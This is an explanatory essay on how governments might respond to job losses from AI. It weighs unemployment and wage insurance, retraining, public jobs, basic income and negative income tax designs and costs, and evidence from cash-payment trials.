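Industrial robots are the closest earlier case with good data. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compares American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 by how far their industries were adopting robots. It estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth and colleagues, 2021) finds no effect on total employment in Germany between 1994 and 2014, because new jobs in business services made up for those lost in factories. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in different roles, and the decline in factory jobs came entirely from firms hiring fewer young people. The American payroll data on AI show the same pattern. However, robots spread over decades, which gave German service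 firms time to grow, and they did only a narrow range of physical tasks, whereas AI could do much of the office work that those firms offered.

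## When unemployment benefits, retraining and job programmes stop being enough

Most help for people who lose their jobs counts on employers creating new ones, as German service firms did during the spread of industrial robots. The state pays people for a few months and retrains some of them in the meantime. Supporters of a basic income or shared ownership expect AI to break this pattern, and their case rests on four premises:

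1. AI displaces a large number of workers, or cuts their pay.
2. The losses last.
3. Most of the gains go to the owners of capital.
4. Few households own much capital.

Any of these premises could turn out to be false. If the losses are small, existing programmes can cope if they get more money. If the losses are large but brief, they amount to a recession, and the usual remedy is to extend unemployment benefits. If wages rise along with output, the state can tax the pay of those still earning to support the people who lose out. If most families owned plenty of capital, its returns would replace some of their lost wages without any new programme. Only the fourth premise, that most families own little capital, is already true, at least in the United States, where the richest tenth of households hold about 87% of shares.

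The first two premises are reasons people would need another income, and the third concerns where the money would come from. The third could hold without the first. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, starts from a labour share of 60%, which is higher than the official 52.8%, so the changes matter more than the levels. In the substantial scenario, AI makes the American economy 8.3% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be, and the labour share falls to 56.1%. Workers would receive only about a tenth of the extra $2.8 trillion, even though unemployment is 4.6%. In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32% larger and the labour share is 45.2%, so workers together earn about $20 trillion, the same as without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain. Some economists who reviewed the model thought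 the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### How long the losses last

Losses can last for the people who lose their jobs even when the economy recovers. The United States lost between 1.5 and 2 million manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007 because of competition from Chinese imports. The places that were hit hardest later regained all the employment they had lost, but almost entirely because new people entered the local labour market. Very few of the workers who had lost their jobs were among those hired. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe this research, by David Autor and others, in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*

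Studies have found that displaced workers often earn less for many years, and that the long-term loss is larger when technology is the cause. A decade after American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, many of the operators were in lower-paid occupations or had stopped working. Men who lost a job after many years with the same employer had a much higher risk of death in the next year, and their risk was still somewhat higher twenty years later.

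This evidence is a good reason to help displaced workers for longer than six months, but it doesn't justify paying everyone, because new workers eventually filled new jobs in all of these cases. Paying everyone would be justified only if demand for labour itself stayed low.

### Unemployment benefits and wage insurance

American unemployment insurance generally pays a laid-off worker about half their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. According to Dynan and colleagues, it suits AI job losses because it already exists and officials don't have to establish why someone lost their job, which would be very difficult with a technology that spreads through the whole economy. But it leaves out many gig workers and anyone looking for a first job, even though young people entering occupations exposed to AI show the clearest signs of harm so far.

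Longer benefits would give people time to retrain, but might also slow their search for work. Dynan and colleagues cite a study in which unemployed people searched harder and accepted lower wages as their benefits ran out. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic, when extended benefits did little to discourage job search. Both findings could be right, because searching harder achieves little when there are few vacancies. That is a good reason to tie the length of benefits to the unemployment rate, as Senator Ron Wyden proposed in October. His bill would allow up to 52 weeks of benefits once unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

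Unemployment benefits end when a worker takes a new job, however badly it pays. Wage insurance covers part of the gap between the old wage and the new one. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost work because of international trade, workers aged 50 or over could receive half of that gap for up to two years. Someone who went from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year.

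The age limit made it possible to measure the insurance's effect. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used records for 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, two groups that should otherwise be very similar. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the difference at the same age among workers whose applications for trade assistance the government had rejected.

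Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the effect was gone after four. Not counting the insurance payments, they earned about $18,000 more over those four years than workers just under 50, who earned $68,630. Without a correction for disability benefits, the gain was about $10,000, according to a chart in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

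Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers spent nearly four months less out of work over the four years. Supporters of the policy had hoped it would also help people switch industries or find better jobs, but eligible workers were no more likely to do either. The programme paid for itself, since the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax. Earlier studies in Canada and Germany found weaker effects, but both programmes had rules that kept people out. The Canadian programme required a full-time job within 26 weeks, and more than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than that. The American programme has since lapsed, and nobody who lost a job after June 2022 can claim.

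Wage insurance looks like the best existing tool for people who can find other work. If there are too few jobs, however, paying some people to search faster mostly changes who gets the jobs. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimate might not hold for a much larger programme. The payments are also temporary, so a clerk whose pay has permanently fallen from $45,000 to $35,000 would receive $10,000 in total, or one year's lost pay.

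### Training and public jobs

General government retraining has a mixed record, but programmes built around particular industries do better. They screen applicants, teach skills that local employers are short of, and help with problems outside the classroom. Dynan and colleagues cite a review by Lawrence Katz and others that found large and lasting earnings gains. Those gains might not extend to people who don't pass the screening, and a programme that places 200 people a year with local hospitals may not be able to place 20,000. Another study found that the effect of trade-assistance training on annual earnings faded within ten years, perhaps because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. AI could make the benefits of training fade much faster.

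Relative to GDP, the United States also spends less than a fifth of the advanced-economy average on training and employment services. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for a programme like trade adjustment assistance, but for workers displaced by automation, which could start at about $700 million a year. If AI displaces 15 million Americans over ten years, as Goldman Sachs estimates, that starting budget would provide less than $500 for each of them over the decade, though Mittal and Manning would let it grow with displacement. The *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, would tax large technology companies to pay for training and for paid work that leads to a credential.

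If private employers don't want enough workers, the government can subsidise hiring or hire people itself. Abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%, according to Dynan and colleagues. This would save jobs in which a machine is only slightly cheaper than a person, but not the job of an accountant paid $40 an hour if an AI can do the same work for $3.

Governments could employ people even where machines would do the work for less money. In the 1930s, the Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million Americans out of a labour force of 50 million. The same share today would be about 10 million people. Paying each of them $40,000 would cost $400 billion a year in wages, less than a tenth of the gross cost of a basic income of $15,000. The harder problem is finding suitable work. Dynan and colleagues argue that the jobs must need little training or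 equipment, give people a sense of purpose, and not replace private employment. Construction now needs too many skills and machines, but caring for children and older people might qualify. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax AI tokens, the units of text that models process, and spend the money on jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. The jobs would include both kinds of care.

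### Scenarios and triggers

Dynan and colleagues set out four scenarios for the next 30 years, without saying how likely each one is. The changes in the table are relative to the Congressional Budget Office's projections.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income | +16% |
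| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The highest-earning fifth | +16% |
| 3. Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The highest-earning fifth | +16% |
| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the highest-earning fifth | +35% |

Dynan and colleagues consider more extensive policies as their scenarios become more severe. In the first, the government mostly has to decide whether benefits and public services should keep up with a richer economy. The second adds more redistribution, such as free preschool or larger means-tested benefits. The third, in which about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any one time, adds unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training. The fourth is the only one for which they consider large-scale public jobs, a basic income, public ownership of businesses and higher taxes on capital.

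Even the fourth scenario is slow compared with what some AI researchers expect. Anthropic's extreme scenario has nearly as much extra output by 2030 as this one does after three decades. Unemployment reaches 11.9% in Anthropic's scenario, whereas Dynan and colleagues assume a rise of two percentage points over 30 years. Gradual losses are easier to absorb because some workers retire and young people choose other careers.

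Anthropic's framework matches policies to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, Anthropic recommends wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain their staff, and investment accounts for every American, which need to start early to grow. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and make monthly payments to people who have used them up or can't find a first job. It would also support rules that slow the pace of displacement, provided they apply to every firm. If unemployment rose above any historical peak, which in the United States was 25% in 1933, Anthropic expects that governments would have to replace the incomes of a large share of the workforce for a long time. It lists a basic income, public wealth funds and worker ownership of AI companies as possibilities, but doesn't yet recommend any.

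The unemployment rate could be a misleading trigger. In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, the number of workers falls by 6% and all the gains go to capital, but unemployment would rise only from November's 4.0% to about 6%, because most of those who lose their jobs stop looking for work. This is close to Anthropic's mildest level and well short of the 8.5% in Wyden's bill. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, the labour share and the number of people in the labour force. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a law could tie some policies directly to these measures, for example by having the government start buying shares once the capital share passes a set level.

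### When temporary support no longer fits

Temporary support stops making sense when the jobs aren't coming back, which could be the case at 6% unemployment but not at 10%. American unemployment reached about 10% in 1983 and 2009, and employers eventually hired again both times. The situation would be different if output were at a record high while more and more people used up their benefits, the labour force kept shrinking, and pay took a smaller share of income every year. A recession could explain some of these signs for a year or two, but not while the economy was growing quickly.

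By then, existing programmes' rules would be hard to justify. Suppose two people have been out of work for three years, and one used to earn $100,000 a year, the other $40,000. If benefits replaced half their old wages, the first would receive $50,000 a year and the second $20,000, although neither is likely to get the old job back. Someone who left school during those three years and never found work would receive nothing. Anthropic therefore proposes that benefits move towards the same basic amount for everyone as they last longer.

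Unemployment benefits with no time limit would be close to a basic income for people without work. Recipients would still have to look for a job, which has little purpose if there are few jobs. They would also lose the money if they found one, which discourages them from taking it. Anthropic warns that some measures for milder disruption could make things worse if jobs are scarce, by tying income more closely to employment. Most of the debate about Chinese imports took place after the damage was done, so it is better to settle these questions early.

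### The value of work

Many people object that money can't replace a job, because work also gives them purpose, company and respect. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots could do almost any job better and more cheaply. Dynan and colleagues report that 67% thought this would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should then get an income, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% a universal monthly payment, while 24% weren't sure. Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, takes this as a reason to develop a workable jobs guarantee.

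The preference isn't overwhelming, and it may be partly because people had to choose between the two ideas. When the Pew Research Center asked about them separately, several years before ChatGPT, 60% supported a guaranteed income and 58% supported a paid national service programme.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports stronger evidence from an experiment with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. One group received a weekly cash payment, another received work of equal value, and a third received neither. Work raised people's wellbeing substantially more than cash did, and 66% of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay. The 2021 version of the paper reports that cash alone did not improve wellbeing, even though the weekly payment was more than twice recipients' savings. But people in a refugee camp have few other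 ways to fill their days, so the experiment is weak evidence about people with a basic income who can study, volunteer or start a business.

Evidence from retirement suggests that being without a job isn't always harmful. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used German survey data to follow people as they retired. Those who had been unemployed became more satisfied with their lives, while people who retired from a job showed no such gain in the 2011 version of the study. The unemployed gained about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice the boost that newlyweds get, according to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). The researchers' explanation is that they still had no job after retiring, but nobody expected them to have one. If so, part of the unhappiness of unemployment comes from a social norm, which could weaken if millions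 of people had no work through no fault of their own.

In both the German study and the refugee camps, the effects were stronger for men, which fits this explanation if people expect men in particular to have jobs. The evidence is therefore weakest for women, who make up about 86% of the exposed American workers least able to adapt.

Retirement may be a special case, though. People tend to see a pension as earned through decades of work, and a 25-year-old on a basic income might not get the same respect. Dynan and colleagues suggest that, if there were a permanent shortage of jobs, the government could lower the retirement age to free up jobs for younger people. This would help only if AI couldn't do the jobs that older workers left.

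## How a basic income works and what it costs

A basic income goes further than open-ended unemployment benefits because people keep it when they find work. Its cost and who would gain depend on details that the term "basic income" doesn't specify.

### Choosing the terms

Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, count a payment as a basic income only if people could live on it without other earnings. Other writers include smaller payments, sometimes called a partial basic income. A common figure in American debates is $15,000 a year. It is slightly below the poverty line for a person living alone, according to Dynan and colleagues, and less than two-thirds of the average Social Security retirement benefit.

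Leaving out children, who are a little over a fifth of the American population, would save about $1.1 trillion a year. But a single parent with two children would then receive $15,000 instead of $45,000, while two adults sharing a flat would receive $30,000. The government could pay larger households less per person, since they share rent and heating, but couples would then receive less if they moved in together.

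It is harder to decide whether non-citizens should qualify. If they are excluded, their taxes help fund a payment they can't receive. Letting them qualify on arrival may make voters worry that the payment will attract migrants. Alaska pays its annual dividend to refugees and to permanent residents who aren't citizens, but not to people who have just moved to the state.

Politicians also use "basic income" for schemes that aren't universal. Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, said in January that his government was considering one for workers in industries that AI threatens, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*. Officials would have to decide which industries qualify.

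Many proposals take some of the payment back as income rises. In Hoynes and Rothstein's notation, simplified a little, someone with income *Y* receives

*B* = *G* − *T* × (*Y* − *P*)

where *G* is the payment to a person with no income, *P* is the income at which withdrawal starts, and *T* is the rate of withdrawal. The payment never exceeds *G* or drops below zero. In a pure basic income, *T* is zero. With *G* at $15,000, *P* at $25,000 and *T* at 20%, a person earning $50,000 would get $10,000, and the payment would end at an income of $100,000. The political scientist Charles Murray proposed the same threshold and rate, but would withdraw only half of the payment.

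Withdrawing a benefit as earnings rise acts like a tax on those earnings. For most of its history, the main American cash welfare programme before 1996 took back a full dollar for each extra dollar a mother earned above a small allowance. A basic income phased out between the middle of the income distribution and the 75th percentile would take back less, but Hoynes and Rothstein calculate that it would still add an implicit tax of about 27% for single adults in that range and 55% for married couples.

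### When a negative income tax gives the same result

Under a *negative income tax*, people who earn more than a set amount, called the exemption, pay tax, and people who earn less receive money from the tax office. The economist Milton Friedman, who made the idea famous, pointed out that a basic income can have the same effect. The World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017) quotes his example, in which a basic income of 1,000 with a 20% tax on all earnings gives the same result as a negative income tax with an exemption of 5,000 and a 20% rate above and below it. Someone who earns nothing is 5,000 short of the exemption and receives 20% of that, or 1,000.

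The economist Greg Mankiw uses a modern version in *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich*. Plan A pays $1,000 a month to people with no income, reduces the payment by 20 cents for each dollar earned, and taxes annual income above $60,000 at 20%. Plan B pays everyone $1,000 a month and taxes all income at 20%.

| Annual earnings | Plan A: benefit | Plan A: tax | Plan B: payment | Plan B: tax | Income after either plan |
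|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $36,000 |
| $60,000 | $0 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| $120,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | $108,000 |

When Mankiw asked a group of Harvard undergraduates to choose, over 90% preferred Plan A. But everyone ends up with the same income under both plans and, as the Tax Foundation notes, keeps the same 80 cents of each extra dollar they earn.

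A basic income and a negative income tax are identical only if they have the same guarantee and the same combined rate of tax and withdrawal at every income, and if the government assesses the same people over the same period. Timing could matter a lot for displaced workers. A basic income still arrives the month after a layoff, while a negative income tax based on last year's tax return might pay nothing until the following spring. Some people also don't claim means-tested benefits. Only about half of eligible families took up the old American welfare programme, partly because of the stigma.

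A negative income tax can also withdraw money faster than a basic income would. *Negative Income Tax and Universal Basic Income in the Eyes of Aiyagari* simulates both policies for the United States, using a model in which households save against bad luck. The best basic income in the model pays everyone 7.2% of average income. A negative income tax achieves similar average welfare on a budget of 2.3% of GDP, because it pays the very poor generously and phases out quickly. Part of the difference is only accounting, since the basic income's budget includes money that recipients return in tax. The rest comes from a design that leaves poor people with less of what they earn.

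### What $15,000 each would cost

The United States had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). Paying each of them $15,000 a year would cost $5.13 trillion annually. The federal government spent $7.40 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year and collected $5.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). To fund the payments without cutting other programmes or borrowing more than it does now, the government would have to nearly double its revenue.

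This gross cost overstates how much money would move from one person to another. For example, an economy might have three people: a graduate who has never found a job, a cook who earns $40,000 and an engineer who earns $110,000. Each receives $15,000, and a flat tax on earnings pays for it.

| | Graduate | Cook | Engineer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $40,000 | $110,000 | $150,000 |
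| Basic income | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Tax at 30% | $0 | $12,000 | $33,000 | $45,000 |
| Gain or loss | +$15,000 | +$3,000 | −$18,000 | $0 |
| Income afterwards | $15,000 | $43,000 | $92,000 | $150,000 |

The gross cost is $45,000, but the cook pays back $12,000 of the payment and the engineer pays back all $15,000, so the net cost is $18,000. This equals both the engineer's loss and the other two people's combined gain. (If the cook were a foreign worker without a right to the payment, the cook would lose $12,000 instead of gaining $3,000.) The World Economic Forum article also subtracts what people pay back, which reduces the cost of a national scheme from about $3 trillion gross to about $900 billion net, before counting any savings from the programmes a basic income might replace.

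Supporters are right that the net cost is the better measure of how much the scheme redistributes. But the gross cost still matters, because the government has to collect the full $45,000, which takes a 30% tax. The cook gains $3,000 overall but keeps 30 cents less of each extra dollar earned. If the cook already paid 25% to fund schools, roads and pensions, the two taxes together would take 55%. If the engineer responded by earning a tenth less, the tax would have to rise to more than 32% to raise the same amount. Cash trials give some evidence on how large that response would be.

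A means test can reduce the tax, but it shifts some of the burden to the cook and the graduate. Suppose the government withdraws 50 cents of the payment for every dollar earned, so that the payment ends at earnings of $30,000. Only the graduate now receives anything, and a tax of about 17% on earnings above $30,000 covers the cost. The engineer is better off than under the basic income, and the cook is worse off. If the graduate takes a first job, each dollar earned up to $30,000 reduces the payment by 50 cents.

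With a flat tax, the rate equals the payment divided by average income, so here it is $15,000 divided by $50,000, or 30%. A similar rate is plausible for the real economy. Anthropic's scenarios imply that American output in 2030 would be about $34 trillion without AI, so the $5.13 trillion cost of the payments would be about 15% of output. No tax covers everything an economy produces, and a tax on half of output would need a rate of about 30%.

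### What happens if it replaces existing benefits

Abolishing other benefits would avoid most of the new taxes, and some supporters also want to do this to simplify the system. Hoynes and Rothstein used a large household survey for 2016 to examine where American benefits go. They adjusted for household size and left out health insurance.

| Type of household | Average benefits per person, adjusted for household size |
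|---|---|
| With someone aged 62 or over, no children | $12,600 |
| With a disabled person, no children or older people | $8,000 |
| With children | $2,200 |
| None of these | $500 |

Among working-age families, much of the benefit money goes to those on low incomes. If a government collected all of it and divided it equally, most would go to people who receive little now because they are healthy, of working age and not poor. Suppose the graduate in the three-person economy receives a $12,000 disability benefit. Abolishing it and sharing out the money would give each person $4,000. The graduate would lose $8,000, and the cook and the engineer would gain $4,000 each without paying any new tax. This is why Hoynes and Rothstein conclude that such a swap would move money up the income scale, and from older and disabled people to everyone else.

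Some poor people would gain, because the current system has large gaps. Among households without children, older people or disabled members, the median benefit was under $250 a year even for those with no earnings. A basic income would reach these households, but a benefit aimed at them would also do so at much lower cost.

The savings would also be too small. Hoynes and Rothstein put the gross cost of $12,000 for each adult at $3 trillion. If the government kept Social Security and the health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, abolishing the remaining major benefits would cover only about a fifth of that. Abolishing Social Security too would hurt most retirees. According to Dynan and colleagues, the average retired worker receives more than $22,500 a year from it and would lose at least $7,500 if a $15,000 basic income replaced it.

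Cogan and Heil, of the Hoover Institution, reach a similar conclusion in *The Economic Impact of a Universal Basic Income*. Their prototype would increase total spending, but the share of government assistance going to the poorest fifth of households would rise by only 8%. By contrast, Hoynes and Rothstein expect a basic income to redistribute a great deal of money towards the poor if the government keeps existing benefits and pays for it with progressive taxes.

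### Why AI displacement strengthens the case

Older arguments for a basic income, such as simplifying welfare, apply whether or not machines take anyone's job. AI adds reasons of its own.

Like unemployment insurance, a basic income pays people regardless of why they lost their jobs. Officials running a programme only for workers displaced by AI would have to decide, for example, whether AI caused the layoffs at an insurer that lost customers to a rival using AI. A basic income also goes to people who kept their jobs but took a pay cut, whom unemployment insurance does not cover.

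Unlike unemployment insurance, a basic income would cover people who have never had a job. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that it also suits a situation where nobody knows how many people will lose work or for how long.

A basic income could also raise total spending. Dynan and colleagues warn that demand could persistently fall short of what the economy can produce if AI's gains go to the richest fifth of households, who save much of their income. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, argues that AI companies will need customers who can afford their products. In the three-person economy, if the engineer would have spent 60% of the $18,000 and the other two spend 95% of it, total spending rises by $6,300. This increase comes from the net transfer, not the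 gross payment. It could be smaller in practice because, as Marinescu notes, many poor households have debts that limit how much more they can spend.

These are good arguments for unconditional support, but a negative income tax with quick monthly assessment would have nearly all the same advantages. Neither would replace most of what a well-paid worker loses. A secretary who loses a $45,000 job would get a third of her old pay from a $15,000 basic income, compared with about half from unemployment insurance while it lasts. Marinescu has therefore proposed combining adjustment assistance for people who lose jobs with a basic income to share the wider shift in income.

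### Inflation, rents and payments to the rich

A basic income would probably just raise prices, as critics often say, if the government created or borrowed $5 trillion a year to fund it while the economy was running at full capacity. This is much less likely if taxes fund it, because they take out about as much spending power as the payments put in. The three people in the example have $150,000 between them both before and after the taxes and payments. Some prices would still rise. If people could afford to turn down unpleasant work, employers would have to pay more for it and might pass on the cost.

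Rents are a more serious worry, since poorer households would have more money and cities can't quickly build more homes. If the cook spends 30% of any extra income on housing and the number of flats is fixed, up to $900 of the $3,000 gain might go to the landlord, but the cook would still have $2,100 for other things. Rents would rise less where builders can add homes. A basic income would also help some people leave expensive cities, because they would receive it wherever they lived.

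If AI lets machines produce far more than people can afford to buy, the extra spending from a basic income is less likely to cause general inflation. Rents could still rise, because AI can't make more land. A basic income would therefore work better alongside policies that let cities build more homes.

Kearney and Mogstad (2019) argue in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* that a basic income would be extremely expensive yet do very little to reduce inequality. They are right about a basic income that replaces existing benefits. The criticism is weaker if new taxes on high incomes fund the payments, because high earners then pay more in tax than they receive. The engineer, for example, receives $15,000 and pays $33,000.

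This also answers most of the objection to sending money to people who don't need it. Excluding the richest 1% of Americans would save about $51 billion, or 1% of the gross cost, and would require the government to check incomes. Excluding the richest half would save far more, but people just below the cut-off would lose $15,000 if they earned slightly too much. Withdrawing the payment gradually would avoid that but bring back the implicit tax. Raising tax rates on high incomes recovers the money without a separate income test. Disabled people would still need their own benefits, because they often have higher living costs and a flat payment doesn't account for them.

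### As output grows

A fixed payment gets easier to afford as a country gets richer. If average income in the three-person economy doubled to $100,000, a 15% tax would fund the same $15,000. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI adds about $10.8 trillion to American output in 2030, roughly twice the gross cost of paying every resident $15,000. But owners of capital receive the entire gain in that scenario, so taxes on wages would collect none of it.

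As incomes rise, the cost of a basic income falls as a share of national income only if the payment grows more slowly than average income. If average income tripled and the payment rose only with prices, recipients could buy as much as before, but their payment would fall from 30% of average income to 10%. Keeping it at 30% would take a 30% tax however rich the country became.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, goes further and predicts a "universal high income". According to Knight, Musk expects AI and robotics to make work optional within 10 to 20 years and says people won't need to save. Rogelberg reports that Musk has said little about how the income would work. If "high" means $100,000 a year for every American, the gross cost would be about $34 trillion, or everything the country would produce in 2030 without AI. Paying for it with a third of national output would require an economy three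 times as large. That is conceivable if machines can do nearly all work, but the state would also have to be able to collect a third of output from the owners of those machines. Marinescu worries that once the winners know who they are, they will ask why they should pay for other people's problems.

It also assumes that extra money can buy what people want. Robots might make cars, meals and medical care abundant, but they can't provide everyone with a house by the sea. If every household had $100,000 per person to spend, the price of those houses would rise, and most people still couldn't afford one.

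## What cash-payment trials found

The tax rate needed to fund a basic income depends on how much the payments would reduce people's earnings. Researchers have tested this since 1968 by paying some people, usually chosen by lottery, and comparing them with similar people who received little or nothing.

A payment can reduce work in two ways. The *income effect* is that people with more money can afford more time off. The *substitution effect* is that people work less because taxes or the withdrawal of benefits reduce what they keep from each hour of work.

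| Trial | Who received payments | Payment | Length | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four US negative income tax experiments, 1968–82 | Low-income families | Half to about 1.4 times the poverty line, shrinking as earnings rose | Mostly 3 or 5 years | Similar families outside the scheme |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 | €560 a month | 2 years | About 173,000 people on ordinary unemployment benefits |
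| Stockton, California, 2019–21 | 125 residents of lower-income neighbourhoods | $500 a month | 2 years | 200 people who received nothing |
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 lower-income adults aged 21–40 | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 2,000 people who received $50 a month |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people aged 21–40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years | 1,580 people who received nothing |
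| Kenya, since 2018 | Every adult in 44 villages | $22.50 a month | 12 years | 100 villages that received nothing |

In the last four trials, people kept the whole payment however much they earned, so any fall in work comes from the income effect. The American families of the 1970s faced both the income effect and the substitution effect. Finland's trial isolated the substitution effect, because the €560 replaced an unemployment benefit of the same size and recipients kept it if they found a job.

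### Effects on work

The most detailed results come from a study in Texas and Illinois designed by OpenResearch, a research organisation that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund. Participants' household income averaged $29,900 in the year before they enrolled, so the payments raised it by about 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues estimate in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026) that the payments lowered the share of recipients in work by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, a fall of 4%, and their partners reduced their hours by about as much.

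Recipients' households received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, but their other income was roughly $3,200 a year lower than it would otherwise have been. They lost 28 cents of other income for each extra dollar of payments and ended up about $8,200 a year better off.

The fall in employment is less certain than the fall in hours. It was 2.3 percentage points in the survey answers and 6.6 points in the records that employers file with the state. The 4.1-point estimate combines the two sources. A summary of an earlier version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* gives a fall of about 2 points. Employers' records miss gig work, but the survey shows no sign that recipients moved into it.

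In the trial by Vivalt and colleagues, cash recipients searched longer for work, and their spells without work lasted 0.8 months more than the comparison group's 7.8 months. Supporters of cash payments often hope that this extra time will lead to better jobs, but recipients' jobs were no better on any measure in the study. The data rule out an average gain in hourly pay of more than 58 cents. Most of the freed time went to leisure, with no measurable increase in time spent on childcare or learning. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but few started one.

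Wage income did not fall among recipients with a bachelor's degree, while recipients in their twenties worked less and may have studied more. These comparisons are exploratory, but the finding on degree holders matters for AI because many of the workers most exposed to it have degrees.

Work fell by similar amounts in the negative income tax experiments. Philip Robins reviewed all four in 1985 and concluded that husbands cut their work by about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four. The OpenResearch reduction of 1.3 hours a week comes to 1.7 full-time weeks a year. The older figures are probably too high, because families received more money if they reported lower earnings, and some hid part of what they earned.

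In Finland, the payment let people keep 23 percentage points more of a new full-time wage after taxes and withdrawn benefits. But Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen (2022) found no significant change in days worked during the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits, which affected the comparison group more. Most of these people had been out of work for some time, and too little financial reward for taking a job was apparently not their main obstacle.

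In the German trial, recipients neither left the labour market nor significantly reduced their hours, according to *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025). Participants earned between €1,100 and €2,600 a month when the trial began, so the payment doubled some recipients' incomes, the Brussels Times reports in *Those receiving basic income do not work less*. But the trial had only 122 recipients, according to INET Oxford's *Employment pilots point to better options for welfare reform*. If 90% of participants had jobs, chance alone could produce an employment gap of about five percentage points with so few recipients. The result is therefore consistent with a fall as large as the American one, and headlines saying that people on a basic income don't work less overstate the finding.

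Small sample size is an even bigger problem in the Stockton trial. Stacia West, Amy Castro Baker and their colleagues reported in 2021 that the share of recipients with full-time jobs rose from 28% to 40% in the first year, while the comparison group's share rose from 32% to 37%. The two groups ended three points apart, but with only 125 recipients and 200 people in the comparison group, chance alone could produce a gap of ten points.

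American cities and charities have since run many similar pilots. *Right on Time* (2026), by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, counts more than 250 over the past decade. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) identifies 122 with evaluations, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomised trials that published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four of those trials paid 500 people or more, and recipients across the 122 pilots got about $12,000 each in total, a third of what OpenResearch's recipients got. The OpenResearch trial is a better guide to the effects of large payments. It also tracked people unusually well, with 96% answering the final main survey, partly because $50 a month gave the comparison group a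 reason to stay in touch.

### When a whole population is paid

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a state fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) estimated its effect by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had closely matched it before the payments began. The dividend did not change the share of people in work, but it raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, but that residents' local spending of the dividend created jobs for others. However, the dividend is small. In 2019 it was $1,606, about a seventh of what each OpenResearch recipient gained in a year.

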